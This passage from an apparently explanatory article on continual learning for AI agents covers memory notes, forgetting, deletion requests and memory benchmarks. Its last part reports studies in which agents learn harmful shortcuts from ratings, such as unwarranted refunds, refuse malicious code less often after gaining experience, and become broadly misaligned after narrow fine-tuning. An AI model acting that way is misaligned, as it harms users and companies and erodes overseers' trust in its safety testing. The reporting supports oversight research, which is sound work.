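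Demoting a note can also cause problems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term functional forgetting for a note that still exists but now ranks too low for the agent to find. Lorica reports a case in which an agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but the harness chose six entries before seeing each task. The right rule appeared only 40 of the 154 times it was available. After correcting a note, a reviewer should therefore check that a typical question still retrieves it.

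### What a review cannot fix

Claude could correct its map because the logs recorded where it had been. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* describes such logs as the evidence for checking a doubtful note. An agent can't find the correct information by rereading logs that don't contain it.

Suppose nobody grades the database agent's answers after the migration, and the agent never lists the columns again. Every log then shows a query on `prc` that returned a plausible price. A reviewer will find that the old rule fits every log and may even label it well confirmed, and further review would only make the reviewer more confident in the mistaken rule.

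The agent needs new evidence, for example from a query that lists the current columns or from a person who knows about the migration. A reviewer with database access could run that query itself. Without access, it can at least record when someone last checked the rule against a correct answer, to prompt the agent to check again.

Logs can also be incomplete. A harness may have replaced the original with a summary, or a tool may have left out something important, as the navigation tool did with the ledge. If the same model does the task and the review, it may misread the evidence the same way twice. Reviewing can also make correct notes worse, since models can lose useful details when they rewrite them.

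### Why training damages old lessons

Text notes occupy separate lines in a file, so changing one leaves the others intact. A model uses many of the same weights for unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on the new examples, and nothing in that calculation protects the old ones. If the loss on an old task is $L_{\text{old}}$, one small training step changes it by about

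$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each gradient $\nabla L$ lists how strongly the loss responds to each weight.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the new lesson and (1, −3) for the old one. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −1, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the new lesson raises the old loss by 0.1 and lowers the new loss by about 0.5. If the step changes only the first weight, the new loss still falls by 0.4, and the old loss falls by 0.2 instead of rising. In a real model, it is hard to find which of the billions of weights are safe to change.

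Researchers measure catastrophic forgetting by testing a model before and after training, using material that wasn't in the training data. They may report the drop in points or as a share of the original score. If the database agent answers 90% of questions about reviews correctly before training on the new price column and 70% afterward, its score has dropped 20 points. For an agent that learns in stages, researchers also retest every earlier task after each new stage. SEAL's falling scores on earlier passages came from this kind of retest. Researchers also have to test whether the model learned the new material, because a model that learned nothing would show no drop either.

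### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to find the weights that are safe to change. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot is a trainable list of numbers, and the model uses only a few slots for each token.

For each batch of new text, the method scores every slot $i$ by

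$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the batch used the slot. $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those that used the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 0.5% of the uses in a new batch. If nine of the general batches also used the first slot, its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.023. If all 1,000 used the second, its score is zero, because changing it could affect almost anything the model does. Training then updates only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main test.

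In that test, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with paraphrases of each. They then measured how far its score fell on Natural Questions, the collection of search queries mentioned earlier:

| Method | Drop in Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

With the sparse method, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. It also forgot less when it learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Updating every slot that a batch used caused more forgetting, so the choice of slots mattered.

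*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues, found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. That was also true here, but surprisingly, LoRA still lost most of the score. Keeping the original weights fixed doesn't prevent this loss, because the adapter changes the model's output on every question. It does make the loss reversible, since removing the adapter restores the old model.

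These percentages probably exaggerate the practical difference. The ordinary model was small and seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions before training, so its score could not fall far. The results also depended on the optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each adjustment. With the simpler optimiser that the sparse method used, LoRA's score fell by only about a third, to 0.09. But LoRA also learned less with this optimiser, scoring 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method.

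This method doesn't work directly on most models, because they have no memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds slots to already trained models. It reports that these models learned quickly and forgot very little, whereas fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at school mathematics problems.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Another way to limit the damage is to change what the model trains on. Training a model to imitate an expert's answers word for word pushes it towards phrasing and reasoning that it would rarely produce itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has the model learn from its own answers instead. The method is a form of the on-policy distillation described earlier, but the teacher reads an expert's example answer to each question rather than notes.

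For the database agent, the teacher could read a correct query that uses `prc_v2` while the student tries to write one without seeing that query. The student would learn to use the new column while still writing queries in its own style.

The researchers checked whether such a teacher is accurate and close to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% as the teacher, when it was shown an example answer to each one. A perfect score isn't surprising when the model can see the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. They then measured how far outputs had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and got 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary imitation and 0.68 for the teacher. This suggests that the student has less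 far to move, though the 0.68 was measured on the teacher and not on the trained student.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. Three skills are a short sequence compared with months of an agent's work. The method also needs a good example for each question, and if the example still uses `prc`, the model will learn the outdated rule.

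### Replay and separate adapters

Replay, an older remedy, mixes examples from earlier training into each new round, so the model has to keep its loss low on both old and new examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this works, but object that its cost grows with experience. If an agent collects 1,000 examples a month and its engineers train it monthly on everything collected so far, the twelfth round uses 12,000 examples and the year's total is 78,000, compared with 12,000 without replay. They can save money by replaying only a sample, but then rare lessons may disappear. A company also can't replay the data that gave the base model its general abilities unless it has that data or a substitute.

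Replay preserves outdated lessons as effectively as correct ones. Before training on the new database, someone has to find every old example that takes current prices from `prc` and correct or remove it. Examples about the unchanged tables can stay.

Engineers can instead train a separate adapter for each task, so that a new lesson can't overwrite an old one. But the harness then has to choose the right adapter for every request. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists wrong choices and conflicts between merged adapters among the problems with using separate adapters. After the unannounced migration, for example, a harness with one adapter for the old database and another for the new one would have no signal to switch. Separate adapters also can't easily share what they learn, so engineers may have to teach both that `vrf` marks verified purchases.

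### Deleting something on request

A correction often keeps the old version for reference, while a deletion request requires it to disappear. Suppose a customer asks the company to erase a product review that mentions an illness. The database agent read the review while answering question 8 and quoted it in a note. Erasing the note is easy, but other copies may remain:

| Where the review may remain | What the company has to do |
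|---|---|
| The log of question 8 | Delete the passage, or the next offline review may write the note again |
| An archive of retired facts | Delete the archived entry too |
| A relation in the graph | Delete it, unless another source independently supports it and the company may keep that source |
| A wiki page or cluster summary | Rewrite the page from the remaining sources |
| An adapter trained on the log | Remove the adapter and train a new one without the log |

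This is much easier if each note, relation and summary links to its source, because a program can then follow the links from the log of question 8 to everything that came from it. Without them, someone has to search for the customer's name and may miss a summary that paraphrased the review. Tracking sources and deleting entries also take more work as a store grows, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*.

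Weights have no such links. According to the same paper, a single record is much harder to trace, expire or delete in weights than in an external store. A finding by Lin and colleagues helps explain why: even in their model, where they could see which memory slots each sentence used, a single fact was typically spread over 100 to 500 slots. An ordinary adapter has no slots to inspect, and its matrices affect the answer to every question.

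Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove an item, usually by making the unwanted answer less likely while keeping other answers the same. Like any fine-tuning, it can damage other abilities. The removal is also hard to verify, because a model that no longer repeats the review when asked directly may still reveal the illness when asked something else. Training a new adapter without the review is more reliable, provided no other training example repeats it.

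A company can prepare for deletion requests by keeping personal details in notes and training only on general procedures. If it has to train on customers' data, it can train a separate adapter for each customer. When one customer asks for deletion, the company can then delete that customer's adapter, logs and notes. With a single adapter trained on all customers' data, it would have to rebuild the adapter for everyone.

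## Measuring whether experience made the agent better

Storing, correcting and deleting lessons takes a lot of work, so a company should check that the agent does better with its lessons than without them. A rising score is not enough to show this. If the database agent averages 0.70 on questions 1 to 10 and 0.85 on questions 11 to 20, it may have learned the table names, or the second ten questions may have been easier.

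A flat score can be just as misleading. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, ordered from easiest to hardest. An agent that learned nothing should score lower as the subtasks get harder, so one whose score stays level has probably learned something.

A high average score is weak evidence that experience made the agent better, because a strong model can guess that `vrf` means "verified", look at a few prices and answer most questions correctly without any memory. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) therefore separates what a model could already do from what it learns through experience.

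### Why recall tests are not enough

Many memory tests measure how well an agent answers questions about something it read earlier. LoCoMo, LongHealth and MemoryBench do this with long conversations, according to Asawa and colleagues. So does Deep Memory Retrieval, on which Zep scored 94.8%.

An agent can pass such a test and still work badly. The database agent might correctly answer "whole cents" when asked "What unit is `prc` in?", then forget to divide by 100 in its next query. The test question points to the right note, but when a user asks about average prices, the agent has to realise for itself that the unit matters.

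Recall tests can also underestimate what an agent has learned, because a model with a LoRA adapter may have learned to write `AVG(prc) / 100` without being able to state the rule behind it.

### Gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same questions in two ways. In one run it keeps whatever it is designed to keep, and in the other it starts every question with no experience. The gain on question $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

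$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers divide the average gain by the most that the agent could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an agent averages 0.60 with experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum score is 1. Its gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 33%. If experience had lowered its score to 0.35, the normalised gain would be −8%.

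An agent that improves from 0.85 to 0.90 also has a normalised gain of 33%, although its score rose by only 0.05. Normalising avoids underrating how much strong agents learned when they had little room to improve. But a company choosing between these two agents would want the one that scores 0.90, so it needs to know the score as well as the gain.

Gain is also noisy, because chance affects both runs. In the database task, one lucky answer can add 0.93 points, which raises the average over 40 questions by about 0.023. Five lucky answers in the run with experience would look like a gain of nearly 0.12, so researchers have to repeat the runs.

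### Continual Learning Bench

The database task comes from Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026. The benchmark has six tasks, each from a different field: writing software, processing radio signals, querying a database, playing poker, forecasting disease outbreaks, and forecasting product demand. Every task has a hidden structure that helps with later questions and that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

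In the signal-processing task, for example, the agent reads 90 radio scans and reports after each one which channels are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss silent ones that it could list if it remembered earlier scans.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory method, and ran each combination five times on every task. These are the results for eight of them:

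| Memory method | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.50 |
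| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.30 |

Mem0 extracts short memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. The notepad holds notes that the model updates as it works, and ACE keeps an itemised playbook.

The best system captured only about a quarter of its possible gain. The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history at the same cost, though its reward was lower. ACE and the notepad did clearly worse.

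Reward here means the score with experience relative to a fixed baseline, GPT-5.4 with no experience. Reward and gain can differ a lot. Sonnet with a notepad had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%, so it must have started well below the baseline. Sonnet with its full history started close to the baseline. The notepad and its instructions probably made the model worse before it had learned anything, and most of the gain made up for that.

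Results also varied by task. With Claude Code, Sonnet captured 65.1% of the possible gain in demand forecasting and 43.6% on the database task. On the disease task, the top-ranked system scored close to zero with or without experience, apparently because it followed misleading correlations in the data.

On the database, the top-ranked system often scored zero on a question without experience but usually got at least some points with it. Most of its gain therefore came from avoiding wrong answers, and less from saving queries.

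### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Asawa and colleagues also split gain into two parts, measured after a task's conditions change. Stability is the gain on the first question after the change (question 21 in the database task), when the agent can draw only on older experience. Plasticity is the gain on the questions that follow, as the agent adapts.

Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning, but it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and agents given their full history generally adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated work under the same conditions.

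This split would help a company choose a method. A company whose database rarely changes needs stability less than one with a migration every month. But the measure of stability is rough, because each change provides only one such question per run. An agent could also do well on question 21 by luck, if the question involves a table that the migration didn't change.

The benchmark shows how agents fail as well as how often. The agents held on to early mistakes even after learning that their answers were wrong, and their memory systems produced false generalisations. None of the systems trained the model's weights, so the results can't be used to compare LoRA with notes.

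### What newer models achieved

All these models are now old. In July 2026 the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed 12 systems, and the top four all used models from the original tests. The leaderboard's averages differ slightly from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 had the same average gain on the leaderboard, 0.241, with its full history and with Claude Code, so the small gap between the two setups in the table may not mean much.

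Anthropic's November 2026 article describes tests of newer models on the database task. 杨 reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses about why its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole process of learning from its mistakes. Its notes contained rules it had checked, earlier answers and warnings about traps.

If the maximum score is 1, the improvements described earlier for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 when they used their notes both amount to a normalised gain of 53%. Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6% in Claude Code, but the two tests differed in how they carried experience from one question to the next, so the difference may not be due only to the models.

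These results weaken the case against notes. In the June tests, Sonnet 4.6 did better with its full history than with a notepad, which fits 杨's account of a model that wrote poor notes. A model that checks its rules before writing them down may not have this problem. Testing this would require running Opus 5.5 on the same questions with notes and, separately, with its full history.

According to 杨, instructions that forced models to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* warns against combining Anthropic's experiments into one ranking of memory methods, because the experiments used different models, data and scoring.

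### Continual-ARC: puzzles that come back

If an agent sees the same question twice, it may repeat its old answer. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) avoids this by bringing back the same puzzles with new inputs. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, and the agent has to produce the output for a grid it hasn't seen. Over 200 rounds, the agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, often with long gaps between attempts.

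The agent receives one penalty point for each example of the rule it requests and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each. If it never solves the puzzle, it receives the full 16 points. An agent that requests three examples, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds receives 4 points, or 25% of the maximum.

After the 200 rounds, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests. One has new inputs for the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles it has never met. They compare its cost, $U$, with the cost $U_0$ of the same agent with no experience:

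$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

This is normalised gain applied to costs, since the best possible cost is zero. An agent whose cost is 4 points when it would otherwise have been 8 has a saving of 0.5.

During the 200 rounds, the researchers use a slightly different measure, because even perfect memory can't help the first time a puzzle appears. Suppose an agent with no experience loses 4 points each of the eight times it sees a puzzle, or 32 in all. An agent with perfect memory would lose 4 the first time and nothing afterwards, so an agent can save at most 28. One that loses 18 in total has saved 14, half of the possible saving.

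On the final test of familiar puzzles, the savings were:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harness with its default instructions | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Harness told to save anything useful | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Harness told to keep one program per puzzle | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Simple cache of past examples | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Program library managed by ordinary code | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The first three rows use prime-agent, a harness that lets the model save notes and files. The cache only stores every example the agent pays for and shows it again when the puzzle returns. With default instructions, both models saved less than the cache did.

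The researchers also tried GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses. By default, none saved a measurable amount, and the reason differed for each. With prime-agent, the model never marked its notes as available to later sessions. With hermes-agent, it stored only general advice, and openclaw never moved anything into lasting memory.

GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in the three harnesses when it was told to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. The harnesses could already store useful experience, but by default the models didn't store the right things. Qwen, the weakest of these models, couldn't follow the same instructions well enough to benefit. It saved 0.34 only when GLM wrote the programs and notes and both models had the instructions.

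Lenton and colleagues report that prime-agent's Python skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load in their runs, so the default results for that harness may be too low. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, but it did not build any of the three harnesses.

### Notes and weights on puzzles the agent had never met

None of the methods based on notes or programs saved a measurable amount on the 100 new puzzles. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another. The puzzles share some basic operations, so an agent could in principle have stored reusable parts, but none did so successfully.

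The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen. For each situation Qwen reached while working through the puzzles, GLM produced its own reply, and Qwen learned to imitate it. Only GLM received the instructions about writing programs. The trained model saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on new ones.

Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent, but 31 in a plain loop with no tools or memory. The extra tools seem to have hindered it. After training it solved 47 to 52, more than either untrained score, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves.

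This is one of the few direct comparisons between giving an agent written notes and training its weights, and both methods used the same teacher model. Training worked better than GLM's notes on familiar puzzles (0.57 against 0.34), and it was the only method that helped with new ones. But it needed a stronger model to imitate. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, and neither worked.

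The result seems to conflict with the ExpRAG study, in which LoRA alone did badly on unfamiliar household chores and retrieval helped. But the ExpRAG store contained successful attempts at those chores, while the Continual-ARC store contained nothing about the new puzzles, so any improvement on them had to come from a more general skill.

More varied experience improved that skill up to a point. When two users each brought 25 different puzzles, the shared adapter saved 0.40 on new ones. With four users and 100 puzzles, it saved 0.39.

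### Tracing what the agent reused

We can't tell from a saving alone which note or program produced it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, 2026) approached this problem by following an agent's files from one game level to the next. Each level was effectively a new task because a strategy that worked on one could fail on the next.

The agent rarely reused scripts from earlier levels, because most had details of the old level built in. Only 33 of 630 references to a script were to one written for an earlier level, and the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a level change.

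Wu found that the agent rewrote its scripts, keeping the general rules and dropping the details, so anyone counting reused files would conclude that it had learned almost nothing. It also learned to replace a fixed value with a parameter that it had to supply for each level. The database agent could make the same change to `electronics_dollars` by making the unit an input instead of always dividing by 100. The program would then still work if `prc_v2` turned out to be in dollars.

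### The order of the tasks

Experience can help only if a later task has something in common with an earlier one. If each of the 40 questions were about a different database, even a perfect memory of table names wouldn't help, and every memory system would look equally bad.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience improves an agent by controlling how tasks relate to one another. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning. Different memory designs got similar results on an ordinary series of tasks, but their differences became clear when later tasks built on earlier ones.

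For the database agent, a controlled series might start with a question about the average Electronics price and a second about verified purchases. The third could be about the average price of verified purchases, which requires the lessons from both. A fourth, about dates in the music reviews, would show whether irrelevant notes get in the way. If the agent does well on the first two questions but badly on the third, it probably has trouble combining lessons.

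A controlled series is better for comparing memory systems, but it may exaggerate how much they help in practice, because real questions don't arrive in a convenient order and many have nothing in common. *AgentStream* (2026) lets researchers arrange existing benchmarks in different ways, so they can compare an agent's results on isolated tasks with its results on a series. A company could get a similar comparison by replaying real questions from its own records in the order they arrived.

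### EBR-bench: learning a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning with a board game too obscure for models to have memorised. The agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. It has the rules and a directory for notes, but must discover the 21 scored objectives itself. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the final score is the better of the last two.

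To measure how much practice helped, Epoch AI also ran agents that got only the two scored playthroughs. An agent that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3, which is its gain measured in objectives.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence of learning, with scores staying roughly flat over repeated play and well below a human expert's. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Better notes seem to be part of the reason.

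Overall scores have risen too. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median human player, and have occasionally matched the best human player, who completed all 21 objectives. But a model that plays well from the start can get a high score without learning much, so overall scores are weaker evidence of learning than the learning scores are.

Astra's first results show how a single discovery can distort a test. Astra found a card that let it avoid much of the game's planning, and its score rose sharply. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because the benchmark is meant to measure broad learning rather than whether a player finds one trick. Finding the trick may well have been learning, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle another task.

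The harness's settings can affect a score as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness compacted the context at 250,000 tokens rather than when it was nearly full. That difference is almost three objectives, as much as most models gained from practice. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. A learning score is therefore meaningful only if the runs it compares use the same settings.

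In July, an outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether agents do this without being told. The scores therefore measure how well agents learn with little help, and the same models might score higher with a better harness.

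These agents are hard to compare with people, because researchers can't erase a person's memory of eight playthroughs. For the 13 people who completed the experiment, Epoch AI compared the best of their last two playthroughs with the best of their first two. This may exaggerate human learning, since the players knew their early attempts wouldn't count.

### What the tests leave out

The tests are short compared with the months or years a company might use an agent. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 90 steps, and Continual-ARC has 200 rounds. Short tests may favour agents that keep their full history in context, and they hide problems that build up slowly, such as thousands of overlapping notes or an adapter updated dozens of times. Longer tests are expensive, and Epoch AI dropped its 18-playthrough runs because the extra practice made little difference.

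Newer benchmarks come closer to real jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work with documents and software, and in its main setting an agent must pass each level before trying the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects. It separately measures how earlier work affects the agent's starting point, exploration and final result, which could reveal an agent that starts faster but then explores too little.

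Most tests also give the agent regular feedback. In Continual-ARC, the agent learns at once whether its answer was right. Users of a company database may not notice a wrong answer for weeks, if at all, so a gain measured with immediate feedback is probably higher than the agent would achieve at work.

No test here compares text notes, a knowledge graph and a LoRA adapter on the same experience. Continual Learning Bench leaves out weight training, Continual-ARC leaves out graphs, and EBR-bench compares models rather than memory methods. Each method's developers used different models and tasks, so the gains they report can't show which method works best.

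The database task could provide such a comparison. Researchers would collect one set of logs from one model and use them to build a set of notes, a graph and an adapter. They would test all three, along with the model on its own, on new questions about the same database, on the database after its migration, and on a database from another company. They would also have to measure the resources needed to build and update each one. To make the comparison fair to the adapter, they would need hundreds of questions with reliable answers.

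## Keeping a learning agent under human oversight

Developers usually test an agent's safety before they release it, for example by checking that it refuses to write malware or reveal a customer's address. If the agent keeps learning after release, its notes or weights change, and it may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

An agent can score higher at its job while becoming less safe. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for learning that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. This can happen without an attacker or any harmful examples.

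### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its past conversations along with the customers' ratings. It went wrong like this:

1. A customer made an unreasonable request for a refund.
2. The agent granted it, and the customer gave a high rating.
3. The harness stored the conversation as a success.
4. When later customers wrote in, the harness retrieved successful conversations as a guide.
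5. The agent connected refunds with high ratings and began to favour them.

The researchers ran the simulation for 100 rounds and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the refund happened between rounds 50 and 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. In another example, a customer asked only what the exchange policy was, and the agent issued a refund.

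The trouble began because the system judged outcomes by customer ratings. Ratings show whether the customer was pleased, but the company wanted the agent to solve problems without giving money away.

The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned better ratings than the proper action, followed by a new query. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, meaning they harmed the interests of the user or the company, compared with none when the history was left out.

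In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. When a user reported being shot, Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because similar advice had earned good ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance and explained that safety mattered more than past satisfaction scores. But Claude took the shortcut in all ten customer service cases, where less was at stake. The researchers designed the histories to make shortcuts tempting, so these figures show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

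### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Experience can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, learn from 50 ordinary software problems by taking notes. With these notes, its success rate on the same problems rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then asked it for malicious code with the same notes in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before learning to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

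Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern with seven models and two memory systems described earlier, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Although the agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, every model then carried out harmful requests more often on all three safety tests.

A longer prompt might have caused this by distracting the model, so the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out:

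| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The cause was therefore the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues think this is because lessons from completed tasks contain instructions for acting but little about when to stop. A note about lighting a stove helps an agent cook, but it also helps an agent that someone has asked to start a fire.

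Experience makes agents less safe partly by making them more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. In these cases, the agent had previously been safe only because it failed. Companies should still count the change as a loss of safety, since the harm is the same.

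As a simple remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its success rate on software problems stayed at 60%. The same kind of instruction cut unsafe responses in the 40 shortcut cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such instructions are very easy to add, but they restored only part of the lost safety.

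Programs that an agent saves for reuse can cause similar problems. In one example, an agent wrote a function that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The function left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose security flaws, eight models behaved unsafely on the second task an average of 65.5% of the time.

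### When training weakens refusals

Researchers first saw this kind of loss in fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the people training it did not intend this.

Shao and colleagues found that the problem persists when models produce their own training data. They tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Across four models, the share of safe responses on a general safety test fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models, both already trained for coding, had refused about a third of requests for malicious code. After Absolute-Zero training, one refused 5.0% and the other 0.6%.

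Unlike the refund agent, which changed suddenly, these models became less safe little by little over 200 training steps.

The researchers examined the training data for one model and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained the same starting model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. The starting model gave safe responses 70.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.3% after imitation. The training process itself therefore seems to cause the decline, as with other forms of forgetting.

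After an agent trained itself to use a computer, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On tasks involving phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent had become much better at ordinary computer tasks, which may explain some of the increase, but it also began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused.

Further safety training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original 64.0%. These experiments did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether an adapter would have done less damage.

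### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully in other areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind.

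In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. They used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and asked each model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Misaligned answers became much more common with both adapters.

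A company could have a similar problem if it trained an adapter on its refund agent's highest-rated conversations, which would contain many examples of the same bad habit. However, these studies used deliberately bad examples, and an agent's own experience is usually more mixed.

Other results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the details of training. Rao and colleagues seemed to cure a misaligned model with only 40 examples of good advice, after which further bad advice no longer affected it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

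Adapter size also matters, and a company can't assume that a tiny adapter is safe. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that rank-1 adapters for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model caused more broad misalignment than rank-64 adapters, and that full fine-tuning caused very little. A larger adapter may have enough capacity to learn the narrow task without changing the model's general behaviour. The rank-64 adapters also fitted their training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

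Emergent misalignment is also easy to miss. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on a standard test of harmful requests, because the model's bad answers were mainly to harmless questions. Earlier work had suggested that sudden changes in an adapter's weights might reveal the problem, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent link between such changes and the model's behaviour. Overseers therefore have to test the model's behaviour on both harmful and harmless questions.

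### What an overseer can do with each store

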